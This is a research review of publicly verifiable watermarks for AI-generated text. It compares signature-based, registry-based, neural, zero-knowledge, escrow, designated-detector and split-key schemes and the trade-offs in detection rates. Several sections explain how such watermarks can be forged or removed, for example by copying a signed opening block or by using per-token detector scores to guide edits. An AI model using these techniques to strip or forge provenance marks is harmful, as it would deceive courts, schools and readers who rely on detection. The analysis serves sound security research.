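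A provider could give people such a copy by publishing the key, which the software developer Tim Bray notes is technically possible and would let anyone check. Bray also thinks AI companies "lie a lot", which is a reason to want a check that doesn't depend on them. But in the schemes companies use now, publishing the key would also let anyone add the watermark. Fairoze and colleagues warn that an attacker could then produce masses of falsely marked text until nobody trusted the detector. The company in the defamation case could reasonably say that anyone might have added its watermark to the article. The court needs a detector that it can run itself but that nobody can use to forge the watermark.

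## The case for watermarks with separate signing and checking keys

Fairoze and colleagues designed a watermark that hides a digital signature in the words of a generated text. Anyone with the provider's public checking key can extract and verify the signature, but only the provider can sign.

The detector also needs no threshold, because a signature either verifies or fails. An unmarked text would pass only if it happened to contain a valid signature, which almost never happens. The university that got 95 false flags from 9,500 unmarked essays could expect none. But embedding a signature takes a lot of text, and small edits destroy it.

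### Writing a signature into the text

The scheme relies on hash functions, which turn any text into a fixed number of random-looking bits and always give the same bits for the same text. The provider publishes a random string along with its checking key, and everyone includes it in every hash they compute.

1. The model writes a short opening block in the usual way.
2. The software hashes the opening block and signs the hash with the secret key. Fairoze and colleagues use a method called BLS, whose signatures take 328 bits in their program.
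3. It adds error correction, which means extra bits that let the detector repair a few mistakes. Allowing for two mistakes brings the total to 360 bits.
4. It masks these bits. A second hash of the opening block gives a random-looking string of the same length, and the software flips each bit of the signature wherever that string has a 1.
5. The model drafts the next block, and the software hashes the draft. If the hash matches the next bit of the masked signature, the draft stays. If not, the model drafts the block again. This continues until the text contains every bit.

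Suppose blocks are 16 characters long, the text so far reads "The council met on Tuesday", and the next bit to hide is a 1. The model drafts " to discuss the ", which has a hash of 0, so the software discards it. The second draft, " to vote on the ", has a hash of 1, so the software keeps it. Hiding one bit takes two drafts on average. The software can hide two bits in each block, but this takes four drafts on average because only about one draft in four has a matching hash.

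The detector reverses these steps. It treats the first 16 characters as the opening block, hashes each block after it to read the bits, removes the mask, corrects any errors and checks the signature with the public key. If the check fails, it tries again one character later, until it finds a valid signature or reaches the end of the text.

### Why only people without the public key see ordinary text

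The mask protects the quality of the writing. About half of the possible next blocks have a hash of 0 and half have a hash of 1. If the software tossed a fair coin and picked a block from the matching half, every block would keep the probability the model gave it. A signature with error correction contains patterns, so its bits don't behave like coin tosses, and hiding them directly would slightly skew the text. The mask makes the bits look like coin tosses to anyone who can't compute the mask.

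Anyone with the public key can compute it, because it depends only on the opening block and the published string. The scheme is therefore distortion-free only for people who don't have the public key, since anyone who has it can run the detector to tell marked text from unmarked text, as intended.

The proof also assumes that every block has enough entropy. If no version of a block is more likely than about one in a million, the probability that it hashes to 1 is almost certain to be within 0.0022 of a half. But a block of 16 characters is about three words, and there are often far fewer than a million ways to continue a sentence by three words. In those places the proof doesn't guarantee that the text keeps its original distribution.

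Sometimes there is almost no choice of next word, as with "Mathematica" after "Principia". If the only likely word has the wrong hash, the software could keep drafting forever, so after a set number of attempts it accepts the closest draft and leaves the wrong bit for error correction to repair. The version Fairoze and colleagues tested could do this twice per signature.

### What the proofs guarantee

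Fairoze and colleagues state their guarantees as text lengths. Completeness means a genuine text passes if it is long enough to hold an opening block and a whole signature. With 16-character blocks that hide two bits each, and no error correction, that takes 16 + 164 × 16 = 2,640 characters. Robustness means the watermark survives any editing that leaves a stretch of twice that length untouched. If the provider writes one signature after another, any 5,280 consecutive characters will contain a complete one.

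They call unforgeability "soundness". They prove that an attacker who has the public key and many marked texts can't produce a new text that passes and shares no block-length run with any of them. Anyone who could do this could also forge ordinary BLS signatures, which cryptographers consider infeasible.

The condition about shared runs matters because the provider signs only the opening block. Suppose a forger asks the model for an article about a council meeting and reads the signature out of it, as any detector can. Without the signing key, the forger can keep the first 16 characters and have another model write a different article after them, redrafting each block until its hash gives the next bit of the same signature. The new article passes detection, and the proof doesn't rule out this forgery because the two articles share their first 16 characters.

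Fairoze and colleagues describe a simpler version of this attack, in which the forger replaces one block at a time. They make this harder by computing each hash from the new block and all the earlier ones, so a forger can no longer change a block in the middle and leave the rest alone. But a forger can still rewrite the article from the start, since everything that goes into the hashes is public.

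They also write that a forgery would have to contain "an overwhelming portion of tokens from genuine watermarked text", which isn't true if the opening block is short. If the provider signed a longer opening of, say, 2,000 characters, a forger would have to copy all 2,000 but could still write anything after them. In the defamation case, a valid signature would prove only that the company's model wrote the opening block. The court would need other evidence about who wrote the defamatory sentence further down.

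Linking the hashes also makes the watermark more fragile. If someone replaces a word near the beginning, the hash of every later block changes and about half of the remaining bits become wrong, but the detector can correct only two. Without the links, replacing a word with another of the same length would damage only the one or two blocks that contain it.

### How much text a signature needs

The length of the marked text depends on the number of bits in the signature, the number of bits in each block and the length of each block. The table shows the arithmetic for a 328-bit signature without error correction. Fairoze and colleagues tested the settings in the first three rows. The last two rows extend their formula to more bits per block.

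| Characters per block | Bits per block | Blocks | Average drafts per block | Characters in the text | Characters drafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2 | 164 | 4 | 5,248 | 20,992 |
| 16 | 1 | 328 | 2 | 5,248 | 10,496 |
| 16 | 2 | 164 | 4 | 2,624 | 10,496 |
| 16 | 4 | 82 | 16 | 1,312 | 20,992 |
| 16 | 8 | 41 | 256 | 656 | 167,936 |

In their experiments, a signature took about 2,000 tokens with 32-character blocks and about 1,000 with 16-character blocks. They report about 1,000 for both one and two bits per block, but by their formula the one-bit version should take about 2,000. Even 1,000 tokens is five times as long as the 200-token text in the earlier examples, and much longer than most emails.

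The watermark in the last row would fit into a short text. But the model would have to draft every three-word block 256 times on average, and in most places there aren't hundreds of natural ways to write the next three words. So the software would often run out of attempts and leave more wrong bits than error correction could repair.

No method of hiding the signature can avoid this problem entirely, because a text can't carry more bits than it has entropy. The marked passage from the first section had 120 bits of entropy, because 80 of its tokens were certain and the other 120 were even choices between two candidates. A Gumbel-max detector with a 0.1 percent false positive rate would usually flag that passage, but a 328-bit signature can't fit into it and would need at least 547 tokens of the same kind of text. The secret-key detector can add up weak evidence from every token because it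 only has to decide whether there is a watermark, while the public detector has to recover the entire signature.

### What Fairoze and colleagues measured

They ran the scheme mainly on Mistral 7B, a small open model, which continued excerpts from news-like web pages. The software didn't let the model end a text until it contained the whole signature. They had GPT-4 Turbo rate 250 texts for each setting from 0 to 100. The average score was between 27 and 40 for every method, including unwatermarked text, and individual scores varied widely. These results are consistent with the watermark doing no harm, but a small loss of quality could easily go undetected with ratings this low and variable.

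Generating marked text took longer than generating ordinary text because of the redrafting, but about half as long as with the secret-key scheme used for comparison, which has similar cryptographic guarantees. In a more detailed comparison of settings on OPT-2.7B, another small model, allowing two wrong bits made the running time much more predictable, because the software no longer got stuck where the model had almost no choice.

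The detector took about 0.01 seconds per text in tests where it was given the signature's starting position. A detector that had to search for that position would take longer, in proportion to the length of the text.

They did not measure how often the detector found the watermark or how many unmarked texts it flagged. They argue that both rates follow from the construction, and for unedited text the argument is convincing. They also did not test the detector on edited text, and their proof covers only edits that leave a long stretch intact.

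### The two limits they concede

Fairoze and colleagues name two main barriers to general use. A signature takes up too many tokens, and it is easy to remove. They recommend the scheme for long texts when robustness isn't a concern. A company might use it to let readers authenticate reports that it publishes unaltered. It wouldn't help the university much, because a student could defeat it by changing a few words on each page.

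They suggest that stronger error correction could help. A code that tolerates 10 percent wrong bits could let the watermark survive when 10 percent of the words are replaced. But the text would have to be longer still, codes that also handle inserted and deleted words are less efficient, and the provider would have to give up linking the hashes. A follow-up paper, *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (Fairoze et al., 2025), established that a public watermark could in theory be both robust and unforgeable, but found that parts of it can't be built without a major advance in deep learning. Milis and colleagues conclude that no cryptographic scheme is yet robust, fast and publicly verifiable at once.

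### DHMark: keeping the signature outside the text

Most of the length comes from hiding a whole signature in the text. *DHMARK* (Fu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) puts the signature in a public registry instead, and the text carries only a 32-bit identifier. The provider signs and publishes a record containing the identifier. A detector then checks whether the text matches one of the signed records, which it can do even when some of the evidence is wrong.

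The software turns the identifier into 96 yes-or-no facts, each combining three of the 32 bits. Every possible next token counts as a vote on one of these facts, for example "fact 17 is a yes". The model is more likely to pick tokens with correct votes, and it picks without this restriction when none is available. To check a text, the detector collects the votes, takes the majority on each fact and counts how many of the 96 results agree with a signed record.

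A token's vote depends on the token itself, the four tokens before it and a secret number. Fu and colleagues compute the vote with Diffie-Hellman, a standard method in which people can't work out the result from the public inputs without the secret number.

In a text of 2,000 tokens, each fact gets about 21 votes. About 73 percent of the votes were correct in the default test, so if the errors are independent, the majority is right about 99 percent of the time. If somebody replaces 10 percent of the tokens, each replacement scrambles its own vote and the next four, leaving about 59 percent of the tokens with their original votes. The share of correct votes falls to about 64 percent, but the majority is still right on roughly nine facts out of ten. The same edit would almost certainly destroy a signature made by the method of Fairoze and colleagues.

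The experiments fit this estimate. Fu and colleagues used Llama 3 8B to generate 2,000-token texts from 30 prompts, each with a 32-bit identifier. The detector recognized all 30 unedited texts and at least 29 after each of eight kinds of editing, which included deleting a tenth of the tokens, replacing a tenth and cutting off a quarter of the text. With 500-token texts, it recognized all 30 unedited ones but only 24 after random deletions. With a 128-bit identifier, it recognized only 18 of the 2,000-token texts after random replacements. They did not test paraphrasing or measure the quality of the writing.

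### What DHMark leaves unsolved

The design by Fu and colleagues needs a test that anyone can run to find a token's vote, while only the provider can calculate votes with the secret number. They have not yet built this test. Their prototype uses a placeholder for it, so the experiments give some evidence about the scheme's robustness but none about whether it resists forgery.

Even a working version of the test would let a forger write text that matches an existing record in the public registry. A token can vote in only 192 ways (96 facts with two answers each), and the detector finds the right one by trying them all. A forger can do the same for tokens that aren't in the text yet, so they could pick any record and have their own model choose tokens that vote for it. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that this is possible when anyone can compute the votes. The signature doesn't prevent it, because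 it only stops the forger from adding a new record to the registry.

They do prove a narrower guarantee, assuming that votes look random to anyone without the secret number. Nobody can get an unsigned record accepted without forging a signature, and unmarked text is unlikely to match a signed record by chance. But the assumption fails for anyone who can run the public test. The guarantee about chance matches also holds only if the detector requires agreement on clearly more than half of the facts, so the proof gives no protection at the default threshold of 50 percent. With a threshold of 70 percent and results for 94 facts, the chance of a false match is at most about 0.05 percent per record.

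That default also makes the reported false positive rate hard to believe. Unmarked text should agree with any record on about half of the facts by chance, so roughly half of unmarked texts should reach 50 percent. At that rate, the detector would reject all 30 unmarked texts about once in a billion attempts, but it did so in the default test. It also rejected all of them at a threshold of 30 percent, which nearly all should have reached. Either the program doesn't calculate the score by the paper's formula, or it applies some further rule.

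Finally, the person checking needs to know the prompt and any other context the model had when it wrote the text, whereas the secret-key detectors described in the first section need only the text. An auditor working with the provider might have that context, but someone who receives a suspicious email almost never will.

### UPV: one neural network to write and another to check

A public detector can also work without cryptography. *An Unforgeable Publicly Verifiable Watermark for Large Language Models* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2023) replaces the two keys with two small neural networks. Its scheme, UPV, is a variant of green lists. The first network takes a candidate token and the four tokens before it, and classifies the candidate as green or not. The second takes a whole text and outputs only whether it carries the watermark. The provider keeps the first network secret and publishes the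 second.

The provider generates random sequences of tokens and uses the secret network to count the green tokens in each. It labels each sequence as marked or unmarked based on that count, then trains the public network to reproduce the labels. The public network also needs a copy of the part of the secret network that turns tokens into numbers. Without this copy, it missed most of the marked texts in nearly every test.

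Liu and colleagues tested UPV on three models with texts of about 200 tokens, a fifth of what the shortest tested signature needs. The public network wrongly flagged 0.4 percent of human texts on average, compared with less than 0.1 percent for a detector that used the secret network directly. Its miss rate on marked texts was also 1.2 percentage points higher. At a rate of 0.4 percent, the university would wrongly flag about 38 of the 9,500 unmarked essays. The watermark survived one round of rewriting, but Liu and colleagues did not test repeated rewriting.

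UPV has no proof that forgery is infeasible. Liu and colleagues argue that it is easy to train a detector from the secret network but very hard to recover the secret network from the detector, and they tried two attacks. In the first, the attacker used the public detector to train a copy of the secret network. The copy became less accurate as the secret network took more tokens as input, until it did no better than guessing. In the second, the attacker compared word frequencies in marked and unmarked text. This also failed unless the secret network took very few tokens as input.

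Both attackers were trying to learn the whole rule for which tokens are green. A forger may only want to get one text past the detector, by testing one change at a time. UPV's detector is supposed to output only yes or no, but anyone who has downloaded the network can read the number it calculates just before that answer, which gives them a score for every change they try. Liu and colleagues accept that access to the detector makes removal easy, and count the watermark as secure if nobody can learn the rule.

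A surrogate detector is a public network that imitates a secret detector. Other researchers cite *Evaluating the Security of Public Surrogate Watermark Detectors* (Imadache, Giboulot and Furon, 2025) as evidence that neural watermark detectors are extremely brittle, whether attackers can inspect the network or only see its output. Neural networks in general are prone to this weakness, since small, carefully chosen changes to the input can flip their output. Keeping the original detector secret doesn't protect the public one from attack.

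### Public proof of a secret check

Some schemes instead keep the detection key secret and publish a key that only lets people confirm that the provider used the detection key honestly. *PVMark* (Duan, Xiang and Zhang, 2025) attaches a zero-knowledge proof to each result, which shows that the calculation followed the stated rules without revealing the secret numbers in it. In the defamation case, the company would run its usual detector and give the court a proof that it had done so correctly. The court would no longer have to take the company's word, but it would still depend on the company to run the check.

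The protocol in *VOW* (2026) also hides the text from the provider. The person checking the text disguises each token together with the tokens before it and sends the disguised values to the provider. The provider applies its secret key and returns the results with a proof that it used the key it had committed to in advance. The person removes the disguise, learns which tokens are green and calculates the score on their own computer. The provider can refuse to answer, but if it gave a false answer, the proof would fail. The patient could therefore check the medical summary without showing it to anyone.

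The watermark itself is an ordinary secret-key one, so it works on short texts. In tests, *VOW* detected 99.4 percent of marked 200-token texts and wrongly flagged six of a million unmarked ones.

But this privacy makes the watermark easier to remove or forge. The person checking learns the color of every token, which is the most useful feedback for an attacker. The provider can't see the texts, so it can't watch for people who submit many variants of one passage, though it could still limit how many tokens each person checks.

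## The case for splitting the key or entrusting it to third parties

*Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) points out that many policy proposals assume regulators, researchers and platforms will be able to detect AI text independently. In practice, these groups have to apply to the provider. Several arrangements could reduce that dependence without giving everyone the power to forge the watermark. A provider could deposit its key with an outside body, use a watermark that only named organizations can detect, prove that it ran its detector honestly, or publish one of two keys and keep the other. These options differ in who could forge the watermark and whom the person checking a text would have to trust.

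### Depositing keys with a regulator

Key escrow means depositing a detection key with a trusted third party, which runs checks for others. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, a 2023 survey, suggests a similar arrangement, in which a regulatory body could watermark all publicly available language models and provide a way to detect them, perhaps with one standardized detection key for every model. The central website in the study for the European Commission would hold no keys and would only forward texts to the providers' own detectors.

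The EU's code of practice doesn't seem to require escrow either. According to Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, providers that sign it must make their detectors interoperable, keep them open at least to verified experts with a legitimate need, and issue digitally signed results. Depositing keys isn't among the requirements they list. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, found that each provider still used its own keys, with no shared detection interface and no accredited body to audit them.

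With escrow, the court in the defamation case could ask the agent, rather than the company it is investigating, to check the article. Escrow could also help test Anthropic's claim that its watermark carries no identifying information. A provider could secretly give each customer a different key and identify the source of a text by which key matches. Nemecek and colleagues point out that nobody outside the company can rule this out by experiment. An escrow agent could collect text from many accounts and check whether the same deposited key detects all of it. If it did, that would be good evidence against separate keys, although a provider could still hide a second watermark under a key it hadn't deposited.

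The main problem is that a secret-key watermark uses the same key for writing and detecting. An agent that held the keys of 20 companies could forge all 20 watermarks, and so could anyone who stole the keys. After a theft, the companies could switch to new keys, but a positive result under an old key would no longer prove much, because the thief might have written the text. The survey also mentions a rule of "last model responsibility", which makes the company whose watermark appears in a text responsible for it. Under that rule, a stolen key would let someone shift the blame for a text onto an uninvolved company.

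Cryptographers can divide a secret key among five custodians so that any three can use it together but any two learn nothing about it. A thief could then no longer steal the key from a single custodian, but every check would have to involve three organizations.

If every model used the same key, false positives would be easier to control, because a single test would replace the separate tests for each company's watermark. But every company would hold the key used to write everyone's watermark, a positive result wouldn't identify which company's model produced the text, and one leak would compromise the watermark for all of them.

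Detection would require little computing. Milis and colleagues measured about 44 milliseconds of processor time to score a text under two keys, so one processor could check a million texts in about 12 hours. Most of the money would go to guarding the keys, vetting users and handling disputes.

### What a third party should report

An agent would also need rules about liability. If a university expels a student over a false positive, the provider could say the agent ran the detector badly, and the agent could say the detector was faulty. Delbianco and colleagues propose that every result come with a signed report identifying the exact detector and the data used to set its thresholds. The report would help establish what went wrong, though it wouldn't settle who is liable.

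They also want detectors to answer "watermark supported", "not supported" or "inconclusive". The detector compares a text's score with those of similar texts known to be marked or unmarked. If the score would be unusual for unmarked text but not for marked text, the answer is "watermark supported". If it would be unusual for both or for neither, the answer is "inconclusive".

Delbianco and colleagues tried this on a simulated tournament watermark with a single round. After they randomly replaced 10 percent of the tokens, the detector's result supported the presence of a watermark in only 24 percent of marked 200-token texts and was inconclusive in about two-thirds. With 3,200 tokens, it supported the presence of a watermark in 90 percent of texts. The real SynthID-Text uses many more rounds, so these percentages don't apply to it.

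The results depended heavily on the choice of comparison texts. When the simulation replaced 15 percent of the tokens but the detector compared the edited texts with unedited ones, it returned "not supported" for 80 to 99.8 percent of marked texts, depending on their length and entropy. An agent who didn't know how much people had edited their texts could easily make this mistake with every provider's watermark.

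### Watermarks that only named parties can detect

A provider could instead choose, each time its model writes a text, who can detect the watermark. In *Multi-Designated Detector Watermarking for Language Models*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) give each approved organization its own pair of keys. If a provider approves a university, a newspaper and a court, it signs the text with its own secret key and the public keys of all three. It hides the signature in the words by redrafting blocks of text until their hashes match the signature's bits, much as Fairoze and colleagues do. Each of the three can then verify the signature with its own secret key, while the text looks like ordinary model output to everyone else.

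This solves the worst problem with escrow, because being able to detect the watermark no longer means being able to forge it. Someone who stole the university's key could detect the watermark but couldn't produce a text that the court would accept. Huang and colleagues also require consistency, meaning that two detectors whose keys are still secret can't get different answers for the same text.

An approved organization can detect the watermark but can't prove its result to anyone else, which Huang and colleagues call the off-the-record property. The approved organizations can work together to produce text that an outsider can't distinguish from genuinely marked text, even if the outsider has all the organizations' secret keys. So if an approved newspaper shows a reader a positive result, the reader can't rule out that the organizations made the text themselves. In a stronger version of the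 property, any subset of them can produce such text, so the newspaper could have done it alone.

A court with its own key could convince itself that a company's model wrote an article, but it couldn't prove this to the public. This protects people who use the model, because they can deny using it to outsiders even after a detector's key leaks. But it would be a serious problem for a student who wants to appeal, or for a university that has to justify its decision to an outside tribunal.

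An optional feature lets the provider prove publicly that a text is its own. The provider adds a commitment to the watermark. The commitment works like a sealed envelope containing an ordinary signature, which only the provider can later open. Nobody can use it to blame another provider. This would suit a company that wants credit for a novel, but a company accused of defamation would have no reason to open the envelope.

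The provider also has to choose the detectors before it generates the text, so a newspaper that joins next year can't check anything written this year. Since the text has to contain a whole signature, the scheme is as fragile as the public signature watermark and needs long texts, which the envelope makes even longer.

### The cost of proving an honest check

With zero-knowledge proofs, the provider keeps the key and proves that it used the key honestly. *VOW* traces the idea to detectors for images and other media from the early 2000s. In PVMark, the provider first publishes a commitment to its key, so that it can't switch keys to avoid an embarrassing result. For each token, it then proves that it correctly computed the pseudorandom number and compared it with the threshold. Finally, it proves that it added up the results correctly.

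Generating a proof for a 2,000-token text took Duan and colleagues about 30 seconds with a green-list watermark and 175 seconds with SynthID-Text, which requires 30 numbers for every token, or 60,000 for the whole text. Checking a proof took less than two seconds. They achieved this partly by folding, which merges the checks on successive pieces of the text into one.

Proving a SynthID-Text result for a 2,000-token text takes one server about three minutes, which is negligible for a single court case. If the university's 10,000 essays were each that long, proving every result would take about 20 days. But the university only needs proofs for results that people might dispute, and proofs for the 495 flagged essays would take about a day.

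PVMark has two less obvious drawbacks. The pseudorandom functions in the original watermarks are slow to prove, so Duan and colleagues replace them with others. The model has to generate text with the new functions too, so a provider couldn't prove anything about text it generated before the change. The proof also reveals the number of green tokens, or the equivalent total for SynthID-Text. This is effectively a score for the whole text, so a provider that gave proofs to everyone would also give attackers the feedback that Pang and colleagues exploited.

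*VOW* is much faster because the provider has less to prove. To disguise the text, the checker turns each token and the two before it into a number x and sends x^r, where r is random. The provider returns x^(rk), where k is its key. The checker then removes r to get x^k, which determines whether the token is green. The calculations use a mathematical system in which nobody can feasibly work out k from the results. The provider needs only one short proof to cover every token.

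The calculation took 62 milliseconds for 500 tokens, not counting data transfer. The two sides exchanged about 13.5 times as much data as the text contained, or roughly 30 kilobytes for 500 tokens.

The person can also keep a record of the exchange. If the patient wanted to show a court that a model wrote the medical summary, the court could repeat the calculation from the text and the record without asking the provider. The court would still have to ask whether the patient tested the whole summary or a convenient excerpt, and how many other providers' keys they tried before one matched, because the record doesn't show either.

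Neither kind of proof shows that a provider uses its committed key when it generates text. A dishonest provider could mark its output with another key and then give a valid proof that the committed key detects no watermark. To guard against this, somebody has to regularly collect new output from the model and check that the detector recognizes it.

### Writing one text with two keys

The remaining option is to put two watermarks in the same text and publish the key to only one. Milis and colleagues trace this to a 1997 method for video by Frank Hartung and Bernd Girod. In that method, anyone could detect the watermark with the published part of the key, but keeping the rest secret made the watermark hard to remove completely. The method's security relied on this secrecy rather than on a cryptographic proof.

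Text watermarks acquired a second key for a different reason, which was to vary the model's answers. With Gumbel-max sampling and a single key, a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, because the key and the preceding words determine each next token. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a watermark developed at Meta, restores the variety by picking one of two keys at random for each token. If the same few words recur in an answer, the sampler switches to the other key, and it turns the watermark off only when they occur a third time.

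Milis and colleagues, most of whom also work at Meta, use these two keys for a split-key watermark. It works as follows.

1. For each token, the software tosses a fair coin to choose the public or the private key.
2. It picks the token by Gumbel-max sampling with the chosen key.
3. The public detector scores every token under the public key and tests the total.
4. The provider scores every token under both keys and tests the average of the two totals. This is its main verdict on whether the text carries the watermark.
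5. The provider also subtracts the private total from the public total. A large difference suggests that somebody used the public detector to change the text.

The detectors have to score every token because they can't identify which key was used to choose each one. A token chosen with the private key looks like unmarked text to the public detector.

Splitting the choices between two keys weakens the watermark. The 200-token passage in the first section had 120 even choices and averaged 260 under a single key. About one unmarked text in 20,000 scores that high. If each key is used for about 60 of those choices, the passage averages only 230 under each key. About one unmarked text in 50 reaches 230 on the public detector. The provider's test averages the two totals, and because that average varies less than either total alone, only about one unmarked text in 500 reaches 230. To match the evidence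 from a single key, the provider would need a text about twice as long, and the public would need one about four times as long.

In experiments with answers averaging about 360 tokens, the provider's test detected 98 percent of unedited marked texts and the public detector 91 percent, at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. With only the first 100 tokens of each answer, the rates fell to 58 and 25 percent, so the public detector would miss the watermark in most short messages. The same coin toss also works with green lists and SynthID-Text.

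### How the difference reveals tampering

Milis and colleagues call the difference T. If nobody has tampered with a text, T should be close to zero, whether or not the text is marked, because the coin treats both keys alike. Removing the watermark with the help of the public detector lowers the public total more than the private one, so T becomes negative. Forging the watermark raises the public total and leaves the private one about the same, so T becomes positive.

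The provider needs to know how large T can get by chance. For marked text, this depends on how much choice the model had at each word, so no simple formula gives it. The provider can calculate it from the text itself with a sign-flip permutation test. The table shows made-up scores for six tokens that the provider suspects carry a forged watermark.

| Token | Public score | Private score | Difference |
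|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.4 | +2.1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.4 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 0.3 | +1.6 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 1.0 | −0.3 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.3 | +0.9 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 0.8 | +1.3 |
| Total | 9.3 | 3.3 | +6.0 |

If nobody has tampered with the text, each pair of scores could just as easily have been reversed, making the first token's difference −2.1 instead of +2.1, for example. Six tokens with two possible signs each give 64 equally likely combinations. Only the combination in the table and the one where the fourth difference is +0.3 instead of −0.3 produce a T of 6.0 or more, so the p-value is 2/64, or about 3 percent.

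A simpler test would count the positive differences. At least five of the six would be positive in 7 of the 64 combinations, or 11 percent, so the same tokens would look less suspicious under that test. It doesn't account for the size of the differences, which matters when a forger has changed a few words a lot.

A text of 200 tokens has far too many combinations to list, so the software tries 50,000 at random. If 24 of them produce a T at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (24 + 1)/(50,000 + 1), or 0.05 percent. Adding one to each number counts the real text among the combinations. The random trials take about 0.28 seconds, in addition to the 0.04 seconds for scoring the text.

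The test is valid only if the two keys are equally likely to choose each token. This condition may not hold if a provider uses TextSeal with a common technique for speeding up generation, in which a small model drafts tokens and a large one corrects them. Sander and colleagues use one key for the drafts and the other for the corrections, so the share of tokens under each key depends on how often the large model accepts the drafts, which is rarely exactly half the time. The provider would have to stop assigning the keys this way or find another test for tampering.

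### Two chances of a false alarm

The provider first tests whether the average of the totals indicates a watermark. If it does, the provider checks whether T is high enough to suggest forgery. If it doesn't, the provider checks whether T is low enough to suggest removal.

This gives unmarked text two chances to be wrongly flagged. Suppose both tests have a false positive rate of 1 percent and the university checks its 9,500 unmarked essays. The first test wrongly finds a watermark in 95 of them. The second test checks the other 9,405 for signs of removal and wrongly flags about 94. Together, the tests wrongly flag 189 essays, or 1.99 percent. Milis and colleagues measured 1.5 percent on 799 unmarked texts, slightly lower because their first test was a little stricter than intended.

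A false removal result may be worse for the student than a false watermark result, because it suggests that they used AI and then tried to hide the evidence. Setting each test's false positive rate to 0.5 percent would bring the overall rate back to about 1 percent, but the tests would miss slightly more marked or altered texts.

A genuine watermarked text that passes the first test then needs to pass only the forgery check. Milis and colleagues ran that check on 5,992 such texts with a target false-positive rate of 1 percent, and it wrongly flagged 1.05 percent of them.

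These rates hold because the first test doesn't bias the second. Swapping a token's public and private scores changes T but not the sum of the two scores. In the example, the two totals add up to 12.6 in all 64 combinations, so the first test, which uses this sum, would give the same result every time. If the first test used only the public total, it would tend to select texts whose public scores were high by chance, and the second test would mistake too many of them for forgeries.

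### Signals that break at different speeds

Milis and colleagues describe two other recent schemes with two signals. Bashir (2026) starts from green lists and gives different bonuses to the tokens on a public list and a private one. Feng and colleagues (2026) combine a robust watermark with a fragile one. Light editing damages the fragile one first, and this damage reveals that the text was edited.

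Milis and colleagues tried a version of the second idea by computing the public watermark from the preceding ten tokens and the private one from the preceding three. If somebody replaces 10 percent of the tokens at random, about 31 percent of the public signal survives (0.9^11) and 66 percent of the private signal (0.9^4), so even a person who edits without the detector changes T. But the public watermark carries half of the provider's evidence, and in their tests paraphrasing destroyed so much of it that the main test missed more texts than the tampering test recovered.

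### Who has the final say

With equal windows, an ordinary paraphrase weakens both watermarks equally, so the tampering test can't catch it. The test targets people who use the public detector, and how many it catches depends on how they use the detector. Milis and colleagues expect a realistic public detector to answer only yes or no, which would limit what such people can learn. The provider would have to host that detector, because a copy that the patient could run at home, or that an email service could build into its software, would contain the public key, and anyone with the key could read the score of every token.

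Splitting the key also doesn't give the court an independent answer. The court's expert could run the public detector on the defamatory article and get a positive result, but the company could reply that somebody had forged the public half and that only its private key can show this. The court would again be relying on the defendant, unless the company proved its private result in zero knowledge or had deposited the private key with someone the court trusts.

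Milis and colleagues suggest licensing the full detector to trusted partners such as social media platforms, investigators and plagiarism services. If a license includes both keys, each partner could write text that passes both tests with perfectly balanced public and private scores.

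## How much a public detector helps someone remove the watermark

Both sides of this dispute accept that rewriting a text can remove its watermark, but they disagree about how much a public detector would help someone do this. In October 2026, Milis and colleagues tried to measure the effect by comparing simulated attackers who could run a detector with ones who couldn't.

They describe their measurement as the first of its kind, which is only partly true. Pang and colleagues had already tested removal with a service that returned scores. But they didn't measure how often the same attacker would have succeeded without the service, so their figures don't show how much the service helped.

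### Removal at three levels of access

Milis and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, answer 1,000 questions from ELI5, a dataset of open-ended questions from Reddit. The answers averaged about 360 tokens, and every detector had a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. The attacker either had a smaller open model rephrase the whole answer or replaced a limited share of the words. Removal succeeded if the detector no longer flagged the text.

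The table shows the attacker's success rates with no detector, with a yes-or-no verdict, and with a score for every token. The detector in these tests used all the keys.

| Watermark | Method | No detector | Verdict | Token scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max, one key | Rephrasing | 70.4% | 81.4% | 99.9% |
| Gumbel-max, one key | Editing 10% of tokens | 1.5% | 1.6% | 72.2% |
| Gumbel-max, two keys | Rephrasing | 82.0% | 92.9% | 99.5% |
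| Gumbel-max, two keys | Editing 10% of tokens | 6.7% | 8.4% | 97.8% |
| Green lists, one key | Rephrasing | 90.1% | 96.1% | 100% |
| Green lists, one key | Editing 10% of tokens | 8.6% | 10.7% | 15.9% |
| Green lists, two keys | Rephrasing | 95.2% | 98.9% | 100% |
| Green lists, two keys | Editing 10% of tokens | 34.4% | 40.4% | 98.7% |

Rephrasing removed most of the watermarks without any detector. Blind editing rarely worked, because the watermark evidence in these texts was far stronger than detection required. With two keys, a typical unedited answer had a p-value of about 10^-13, while the detector flags anything below 10^-3.

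Token scores help so much with light editing because they show which tokens carry the evidence. Under Gumbel-max, the highest-scoring tenth of the tokens in an unmarked text accounts for about a third of the total score, and high scores are even more common in marked text. An attacker who can see the scores can use every edit to replace a high-scoring token, while one who can't see them mostly replaces tokens that contribute little.

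With green lists, each token counts as either 0 or 1, so the evidence is less concentrated in a few tokens. That is probably why token scores raised the success of light editing only to 15.9 percent with one green-list key. With two keys, the watermark starts out weaker.

### Why a score for the whole text gives away nearly as much

A detector that returns only a single p-value for the whole text also lets an attacker estimate what each word contributes. The statistics behind the p-value are public, so anyone who knows it and the number of tokens can work out the score. In the 200-token example from the first section, a p-value of 0.00005 corresponds to a score of 260. If the attacker removes one word and the new p-value corresponds to a score of 257, removing that word lowered the score by three points.

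Not all of those three points come from the missing word, because removing it also changes the values of the next few tokens. This makes the estimate for any single word imprecise, but an attacker mainly wants to know whether a change lowered the total score, and the detector reports that directly. When another model is rewriting the text from the beginning, the estimate is exact, because each candidate word is added at the end and no later tokens are affected.

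Milis and colleagues derive this result but don't report separate success rates for attackers who see only a p-value. Pang and colleagues' results support it, since their service also returned one score for the whole text.

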